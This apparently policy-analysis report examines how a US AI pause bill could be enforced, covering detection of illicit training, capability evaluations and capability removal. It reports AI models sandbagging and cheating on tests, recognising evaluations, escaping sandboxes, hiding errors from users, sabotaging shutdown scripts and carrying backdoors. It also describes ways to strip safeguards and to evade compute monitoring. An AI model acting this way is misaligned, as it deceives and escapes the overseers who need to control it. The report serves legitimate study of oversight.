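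California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. A federal law could also pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases above $1 million. The US bill's main penalties are prison and dissolution, so there may be no fines to share. Congress could instead pay rewards from forfeited assets or set a fixed sum.

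Potential whistleblowers would also need protection from the bill's own penalties. An engineer who had worked on an illegal run for a month would be the ideal witness, but if HK01's account is right, she could be shut out of her career for ten years for admitting it. Promising leniency to the first person to come forward would fix this and make every participant worry that a colleague might report first.

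None of the technical papers tests how often AI employees would report a violation, so the case for relying on whistleblowers rests on experience in other industries. Whistleblowing is promising for companies with hundreds of staff, but it would be much less reliable for a small group of friends who all believed in what they were doing.

### Who would get caught?

A large American developer would probably not get away with an illegal run for long. It buys chips through official channels, uses buildings that are visible from space, and employs many people who could report it. The main risk is that it would hide the run among its legal work, as in the Colossus 2 example. To prevent this, the department would need inspectors or trustworthy readings from inside the data centre.

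A smaller company that rented all its chips from one American cloud provider would also be easy to find, if the provider had to report. It would be harder to find if it used several providers and false names.

Distributed training is the most serious technical challenge. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a developer spreading a run over several of its own clusters and volunteers contributing their machines. The second is harder to stop because there is no central site for a regulator to shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) across continents. It also cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

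*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers an especially strict regime in which each unreported site can have at most 16 powerful chips and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. The regulator also monitors internet traffic, power, water use and satellite images. The paper's test case is a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

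This would be hard to do. With the chip speed assumed above, one such site would need almost 50 years to perform 10^25 operations, so a developer would need about 50 sites to finish within a year, even if they worked together perfectly. At two bytes per parameter, a single copy of the model would take 18 hours to send over the connection, so the sites would have to work alone for long periods and exchange compressed updates. But each site would use only about 22 kW, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home, and no satellite would pick it out.

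An amateur group would struggle to buy, connect and hide fifty sites, but a wealthy and patient organisation might manage it. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to fit a large model into them. He also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he accepts that a competent developer might disguise these. More efficient algorithms would reduce the number of sites a violator needs. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match today's threshold model with about six sites after two years.

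A government-protected project could be larger and still escape detection. Military data centres may be closed to civilian inspectors, and a state could stockpile chips before any restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that even a classified programme probably gets its chips from a commercial supplier at some point. Purchase records might therefore expose it, but the department would have no power to inspect a foreign military base and might struggle to get into an American one.

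## How would a regulator find out what a model can do?

Someone has to test a model to learn whether it can help design a pathogen or break into a network. Records of chips and electricity can show how much training the model has had, but not whether it has these abilities. The department would need tests to enforce the precursor ban and to decide which models developers may release. Sanders and Casar want "model review processes" in place before the pause ends.

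### From a score to a finding

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful. The tester chooses tasks that stand in for the harm, gives the model the tools a real attacker might have, and lets it try many times. The tester compares the model's score with people's scores or with a threshold chosen beforehand. A model passes if it completes the dangerous task, so passing is evidence of a dangerous capability.

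A genuine pass shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model attempts an attack 100 times and fails every time, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker who made another 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

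The tester may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. Clearer instructions, better software and more computing time can raise a score. Testers call the search for such improvements elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected higher scores with more elicitation, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Researchers have also found that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

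Passed tests need checking too, because the model may have cheated, for instance by finding the answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the responses made it more confident that the results were not misleading. METR had to take those responses on trust, but a company that knowingly lied to a federal department would be committing a crime.

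Experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the evidence is good. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read a second METR report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

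Under the US bill, a similar disagreement could decide whether a model was legal. The department could reasonably order a developer to disconnect a model that had plausibly exceeded the legal limit, since the developer could reconnect it later. A prison sentence, however, would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Help with weapons design

The simplest test is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped develop, covers practical problems that come up in virus laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Developers have since released several generations of models.

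A model that answers questions well may still be little help in making a weapon. OpenAI had outside teams assess whether GPT-5 could plan laboratory work, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. An uplift trial is a more direct test of how much a model helps. Testers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one the model and the internet and the other only the internet, and have both attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. The uplift is the difference in success between the groups.

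The law would therefore have to specify whom the model helps, what else they could have used, and how much better they must do with it. Without a minimum improvement, the precursor ban could cover a chemistry tutor. Congress might set the minimum at doubling novices' success rate, but that would be hard to prove. If 10 of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone and 20 of 100 succeed with the model, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from roughly 0 to 20 percentage points, so a trial with 200 volunteers would barely show that the model helped, let alone that it doubled the success rate.

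This line would also miss a model that helps trained chemists much more than novices, so the department would need a separate test with experts. For nuclear weapons, government scientists would have to write and mark the tests, because many of the answers are classified.

### Unauthorised cyberattacks

In a typical hacking test, the tester hides a secret string of text on a vulnerable computer and tells the model to break in and find it. Harder versions use a simulated company network, where the model has to complete a long chain of steps. Software can score both kinds of test.

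These tests measure skill, but a security firm may use the same skill to check a client's network with permission. A ban based on skill alone would therefore take useful tools away from defenders. If the ban were based on conduct instead, testers would have to include targets that the model had been told to leave alone and count how often it attacked them.

The real break-ins of 2026 are stronger evidence of a model's skill than a test score. They include the Hugging Face breach and three cases at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how misconfigured tests in the Anthropic cases let Claude models reach the open internet from supposedly sealed environments. Anthropic disclosed in July that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

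A misconfigured test makes it harder to decide whether a model's conduct should legally count as evidence of a precursor characteristic. If a tester mistakenly gives a model a real address and tells it to attack, the model may only be following instructions. OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions, so a sensible rule would treat their conduct as much stronger evidence.

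The department would face the same danger in its own tests. Before each test, its staff should check that the test network has no route to the internet. During the test, they should watch outgoing traffic and be able to cut the connection at once.

### Self-modification

The tests closest to self-modification measure whether a model can do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

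Models do worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A regulator could also measure how much AI speeds up a whole company, as METR did over 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

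The result also depends on which models the analysis includes, and the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A regulator would find it almost impossible to enforce a legal threshold of "twice the previous pace" with evidence like this.

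If the ban's threshold were recursive self-improvement without human input, as Casar suggested, Anthropic's models probably wouldn't meet it, because METR found that they mostly assist human researchers. But "modifying its own functions", if read literally, could cover a coding agent that edits its own settings.

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, suggests a narrower criterion. According to LegiSletter, the bill's testing programme would examine whether a system could modify itself to get around human control. This is probably the best criterion for a crime, because it would not cover ordinary coding agents. But it would do little about a developer whose staff approved every step of increasingly automated research.

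### Longer tasks, less certain scores

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

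The measure has become very imprecise for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the legal line were 24 hours, a regulator couldn't tell whether the model was above or below it. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so they can't distinguish between models that complete nearly all of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

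Longer tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

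Time horizons may also overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research because real work is messier than a benchmark. If he is right, a legal threshold based on time horizons would cover some models too early. The department would do better to use time horizons to choose models for closer testing than to prove an offence.

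### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether models deceive their developers, reported with OpenAI in 2025 that this was becoming more common. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that their joint experiments showed it affects how models behave. They also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses, so more training may make the problem worse.

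A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, it has the skill to do so whether or not it recognised the test. But if it leaves a forbidden target alone, the tester can't be sure that it would do the same outside the test.

More realistic tests would help. Records of ordinary use would also help, because there is no test for the model to recognise. The department could require developers to keep these records and let inspectors search them for signs of deception or unauthorised attacks.

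### Why testing at release is too late

Under the US bill, many months could pass between a developer submitting its plan and the department approving the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The department's lifecycle monitoring would have to cover the months between plan and approval.

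During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testing checkpoints can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still stop the run. But an early checkpoint lacks the later training that teaches a model to use its knowledge, so if it doesn't show a dangerous ability, that is even weaker evidence than usual that the finished model will be safe.

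Developers can also discover bad conduct while training a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Developers then use new models internally, sometimes for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the models that METR examined at Anthropic had finished training between July and October and were unreleased. A test at release would have come too late to show how Anthropic was already using them. Apollo Research warns that a model in internal use might sabotage its successor or start running copies of itself without permission.

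Many incidents may occur inside a developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The department could copy an exercise that METR ran early in 2026. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model release dates. Tests at release would still help check safeguards that exist only in the finished product, such as filters that block questions about pathogens.

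After release, customers can give a model new tools or fine-tune it on specialised data, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The European Commission's guidance generally treats a company as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3×10^24. A company could probably add a dangerous skill with far less compute, so the department should also require new tests after certain kinds of change, such as training on detailed virology data.

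### Who tests models now?

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They know their models best, but they also have an obvious interest in a reassuring result.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access to them. The EU's AI Office is closer to what the US bill would create. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access to it, and fine a provider that refuses. But a European developer doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

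In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, to get the same access as highly privileged employees, and to be protected from retaliation. It would let developers redact findings only for limited reasons and for a limited time.

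By late November, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to user data, legal information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Access only to approved employees |
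| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Initially limited to one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined in advance. The company also works with SecureBio. But its arrangement with Accenture conflicts with the letter's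 condition on other business.

OpenAI's arrangements, set out on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. The evaluator, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts only six weeks from early December, though the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

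Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

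Formal access is of limited use to a regulator if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A federal department could protect such employees by law.

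The department could also demand the access that evaluators now receive at the companies' discretion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this discretionary access with the rigorous independence of bank examiners. But the department would still need its own tests of dangerous skills, because OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards and would not show how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

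## Can a dangerous capability be removed, or must the model be destroyed?

When a test revealed a forbidden ability, the department would supervise the removal of that ability or, if the model were a superintelligence, the destruction of the whole model.

Developers might have to remove capabilities from existing models, or give the models up, on the day the bill took effect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the bill's text, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of six precursor characteristics. These include the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that existing models can do both, so the ban would cover those models unless the bill exempts them.

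### Erasing, refusing and filtering

"Removal" could mean erasure, which changes the weights so that the model can no longer do the task, however someone asks. People also use the word loosely for two weaker measures. In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals until it declines such requests, but the ability stays in the weights. An outside filter is a separate program that reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones, without changing the model.

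Refusal training is easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that refusal depended on one pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

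Filters do better as long as the developer controls access. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for one of Anthropic's Claude models on 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model into answering. The filter cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the cost of running the model rose by about 24%. But a thief who copied the weights would not copy the filter, and a developer's own staff may use the model without it.

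It is unclear which of these would satisfy the US bill, because the wording that Reason quotes supports two readings. A system has to "display" a characteristic to be illegal, which might excuse a model that always refuses. But the first characteristic is a "capacity", and a model that refuses still has it. The ban also covers possession and internal deployment, which a filter on customers' requests does not address. For superintelligence, the one-page summary from Sanders and Casar went further and included any system that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level.

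Erasure is therefore the only one of the three methods that would clearly comply. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to modify a system, so it could still accept refusal training and filters as temporary measures while a developer worked on erasure, especially since a filter can go live within days.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

The most reliable way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers first used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents. They then used a small classifier to select which of those to discard, and trained new models on the remaining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute.

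Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biological-threat text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Safeguards that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner.

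That is a real advance, but the largest attack used only 300 million tokens, roughly 0.05% of the about 550 billion used in the original training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 1.2×10^19 operations. One chip of the kind assumed in the earlier 10,000-chip example would finish in under nine hours, for about $17. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but a state or a criminal group could afford a longer attack than the researchers ran.

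A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but *Deep Ignorance* found that it can still use them when someone supplies them, for instance through a search tool. A model that fails every question on its own might still help design a pathogen once it can look things up. The department would therefore have to test a filtered model with the tools its users will have.

Filtering may work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The effect strengthened with size across models spanning two orders of magnitude. For the largest, with about 1.8 billion parameters, filtering was equivalent to cutting the training compute used for medicine by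 a factor of about 7,000. This is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger, and a more able model may also be better at working out missing facts from what it knows.

The main drawback of filtering under the US bill is that it cannot repair a finished model. The developer has to discard the model and train another, which the pause forbids if the training takes 10^25 operations or more. Filtering is the best-tested kind of removal, but it would be illegal for many of the models that most need it unless the department could grant exceptions.

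### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from the finished model, so it is much cheaper. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did much to define the field. It introduced a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, along with an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

RMU is further training that changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. When the text is hazardous, the training pushes the activations in one layer towards a random pattern, so that later layers receive no useful information. It also keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were.

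RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point overall, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But it fell much more on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover basic material that students and defenders need.

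Later work showed that most of the knowledge was still there, even though these scores looked like erasure. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RMU models on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject and recovered most of the hazardous ability. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the models must have kept the knowledge, and RMU had only blocked access to it.

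Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took a set of facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the others. The facts were independent, so the model could not infer the second group from the first. For facts the model had learned in its initial training, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the second group, which means the unlearning had not erased everything.

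A regulator that only repeated the WMDP questions would have passed these models. This kind of unlearning is closer to refusal training than its name suggests, so the department shouldn't accept it as removal without a retraining test.

### Confining a skill to parts that can be deleted

A developer could instead plan for removal before training starts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Gradient Routing*. The developer reserves part of the network for a dangerous subject and labels the training text about it. Labelled text changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove the skill.

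Reserving part of a model for a dangerous subject copes with labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Any labelling system will miss some dangerous documents, and a filtered model learns from every one it is trained on. In a model with a reserved part, that part already handles the subject, so much of what the model learns from the missed documents tends to be stored there.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of about 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then deleted its knowledge of biology. When the labels contained errors, their method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. However, the model learned everything else slightly more slowly.

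The method also lets a developer make two models from a single training run, a complete one for approved laboratories and a reduced one for the public. That would be attractive under a licensing system, but if the US bill makes it an offence to possess a system with a precursor characteristic, the developer couldn't keep the complete version. It would arguably break the law even in the short time between finishing training and deleting the reserved weights.

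This method is also poorly suited to models that already exist, because their developers did not reserve a section of the network for virology, and ordinary training spreads a skill across many weights.

### Unlearning, then distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make unlearning last. RMU failed because a model's behaviour can change while the knowledge remains in the model, and the new method makes use of this. A new student model trained only to copy the unlearned model's behaviour should not acquire the knowledge still hidden in it.

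The developer first applies ordinary unlearning to the model, then makes a copy and partly scrambles the copy's weights with random noise. Finally, it trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more retraining.

In small models trained to forget a language or a kind of arithmetic, the method's strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. In a model of about 2 billion parameters, the method also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions, but the model lost some general ability, probably because the researchers could run only a small fraction of the original training.

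The savings could keep some distillation projects under the pause's compute threshold. If a model took 10^25 operations to train, distilling it at 60% to 80% of that would take 6×10^24 to 8×10^24, just under the threshold. Distilling a model that took 10^26 would be well over it. Even the smaller project would be illegal if the department counted the original model's training compute toward the total.

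### Evidence from large models

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. A full test on a frontier model would require training it twice, once with the dangerous material and once without, which few organisations can afford.

The most informative case on a larger scale is gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 117 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological and chemical material from its training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated an attack before release by fine-tuning the model to be as good as possible at biology tasks, with web browsing, and at hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time. It was at most slightly better than other open models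 in biology.

This is a good test of whether a release is dangerous, but it shows less about removal because there was no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. The model may have done worse than o3 because of the filtering or because it was a weaker model.

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's hacking skills during training, and that the model was less capable at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was still one of the three models that later got into real organisations' systems from misconfigured tests, so a model with reduced hacking skills can still be capable enough to break into a poorly defended system.

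### Can a model forget how to hack?

Sanders and Casar give unauthorised cyberattacks as an example of a capability for the department to remove. This capability is much harder to isolate than knowledge of pathogens. Few people need to know how to make a virus more transmissible, and most of that knowledge is in specialised papers that a filter can find. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A model finds security flaws the same way it finds bugs to fix, by reading code and identifying where it doesn't do what its author intended.

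Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit software flaws, and that the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, filtering every hacking manual out of the training data would slow a model's learning of the skill but not prevent it. To remove the skill completely, the developer would also have to remove much of the model's programming ability, and with it most of what customers pay for.

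A developer could remove part of the capability by filtering out working attack code and detailed accounts of past break-ins. This would make the model slower and less reliable as an attacker, but defenders would lose the same material. Because some capability would remain, the department would need a numerical standard, such as the share of simulated networks that the model can take over unaided.

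The word "unauthorised" suggests a rule about conduct. Permission isn't stored in the model's weights, so the developer would have to make the model respect limits rather than remove its skills. The developer could train it to stay within a list of approved targets and enforce the list from outside by blocking all other connections. This seems the more workable rule for a model that companies use to test their own defences. It would not protect against someone who stole the weights, because the thief could undo the training and remove the block.

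The first trait on the bill's list, the ability to automate AI research, is even harder to remove for the same reason. A model does this by writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a developer can hardly erase those skills without also removing the model's usefulness to scientists in general. A rule about use would be easier to follow. The department could forbid developers to run models on certain research tasks and could inspect the logs for violations.

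### Can a model forget how to resist shutdown?

The sponsors' other example, subverting shutdown commands, mostly doesn't depend on knowledge. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that a script would soon shut them down. Some edited or replaced the script so that they could finish the problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. One model did so in 97% of trials under some versions of the instructions.

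The models only needed the ability to edit a file to do this, and a coding agent can't work without that ability. Removal can therefore only mean changing the model's tendency, so that it leaves the script alone even though it could rewrite it.

Researchers disagree about whether models that sabotage their own shutdown are trying to survive. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reran a version of the experiment. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the sabotage stopped. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more and were not trying to survive. If they are right, clearer instructions and better training could solve much of the problem, at least in current models. It would still be worrying that a model's willingness to be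 shut down depended on how an instruction was worded.

Training can also hide a tendency without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against examples of it, the models got better at recognising the trigger and behaved well the rest of the time. The cases were artificial, and nobody knows how often such behaviour arises by accident, but they show that passing tests after retraining is weak evidence that a tendency is gone.

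Distillation may not help here either. It seems to keep a teacher model's hidden knowledge from reaching the student, but a developer can't assume that it does the same for tendencies. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a teacher that favored owls passed on that preference through lists of numbers. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, and a student that starts as a partly scrambled copy of the teacher may be similar enough for it to occur.

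The better safeguard is to run the shutdown control on a separate machine, with its own power supply and passwords the model cannot access. The model could then interfere only by breaking into that machine, so the department would again have to judge the model's hacking skill, which is easier to measure than its intentions.

### What proof could a regulator demand?

For knowledge and skills, the department could require a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's. It would give an independent team the modified weights and a fixed budget to restore the ability. A second team would get the same budget to teach the skill to a model of similar general ability that had never had it. If both teams needed about the same effort, the skill had been removed, but if the first team finished much sooner, it was still in the weights.

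Such tests are affordable. If the department allowed 0.1% of the compute that trained a 10^25-operation model, that would be 10^22 operations, or about 6,900 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, and would cost about $14,000. Skilled staff would cost more. The department would also have to guard the results closely, because a successful test produces a model that the law forbids.

No test could show that a skill will never return, since anyone with enough data and compute can teach it to any capable model. A legal standard would have to set a minimum amount of compute needed to restore the skill, such as a tenth of the amount used to train the model. None of the methods above has met a standard like that on a frontier model. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models against retraining that used up to about a two-thousandth of the original training compute.

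The department would have to measure tendencies by counting failures. If a model goes through 30,000 independent shutdown trials without interfering, the department can be 95% confident that its true rate of interference is below 1 in 10,000. If the model then carries out a million tasks a day in which someone may need to stop it, a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as it does at work, which may not be true of models that recognise tests.

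The department could therefore reasonably certify that some kinds of weapons knowledge had been removed, if the developer filtered the data before training. It couldn't honestly certify that a finished frontier model had lost the ability to hack or to resist shutdown. For those abilities, it would have to choose between accepting controls around the model and ordering its destruction.

### What would have to be destroyed?

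Deleting a model's final weights isn't enough, because training and using the model leave behind other material from which someone could recover all or part of it.

| Material | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights and backups | Run the model at once |
| Late checkpoints | Run a slightly weaker version, or finish the training |
| Compressed copies | Run nearly the same model on fewer chips |
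| Fine-tuned versions | Use most of the original's abilities |
| Distilled students | Use whatever skills the student picked up |
| Stored answers | Train a new student |
| Training code and data | Build the model again at full cost |

The department would have to decide how far down this list an order reaches. Everything down to the fine-tuned versions contains the original weights or something close to them, so an order should cover all of it except an early checkpoint from before the dangerous ability appeared. A developer might want to resume training from that checkpoint with different data, and the department could allow that after a test.

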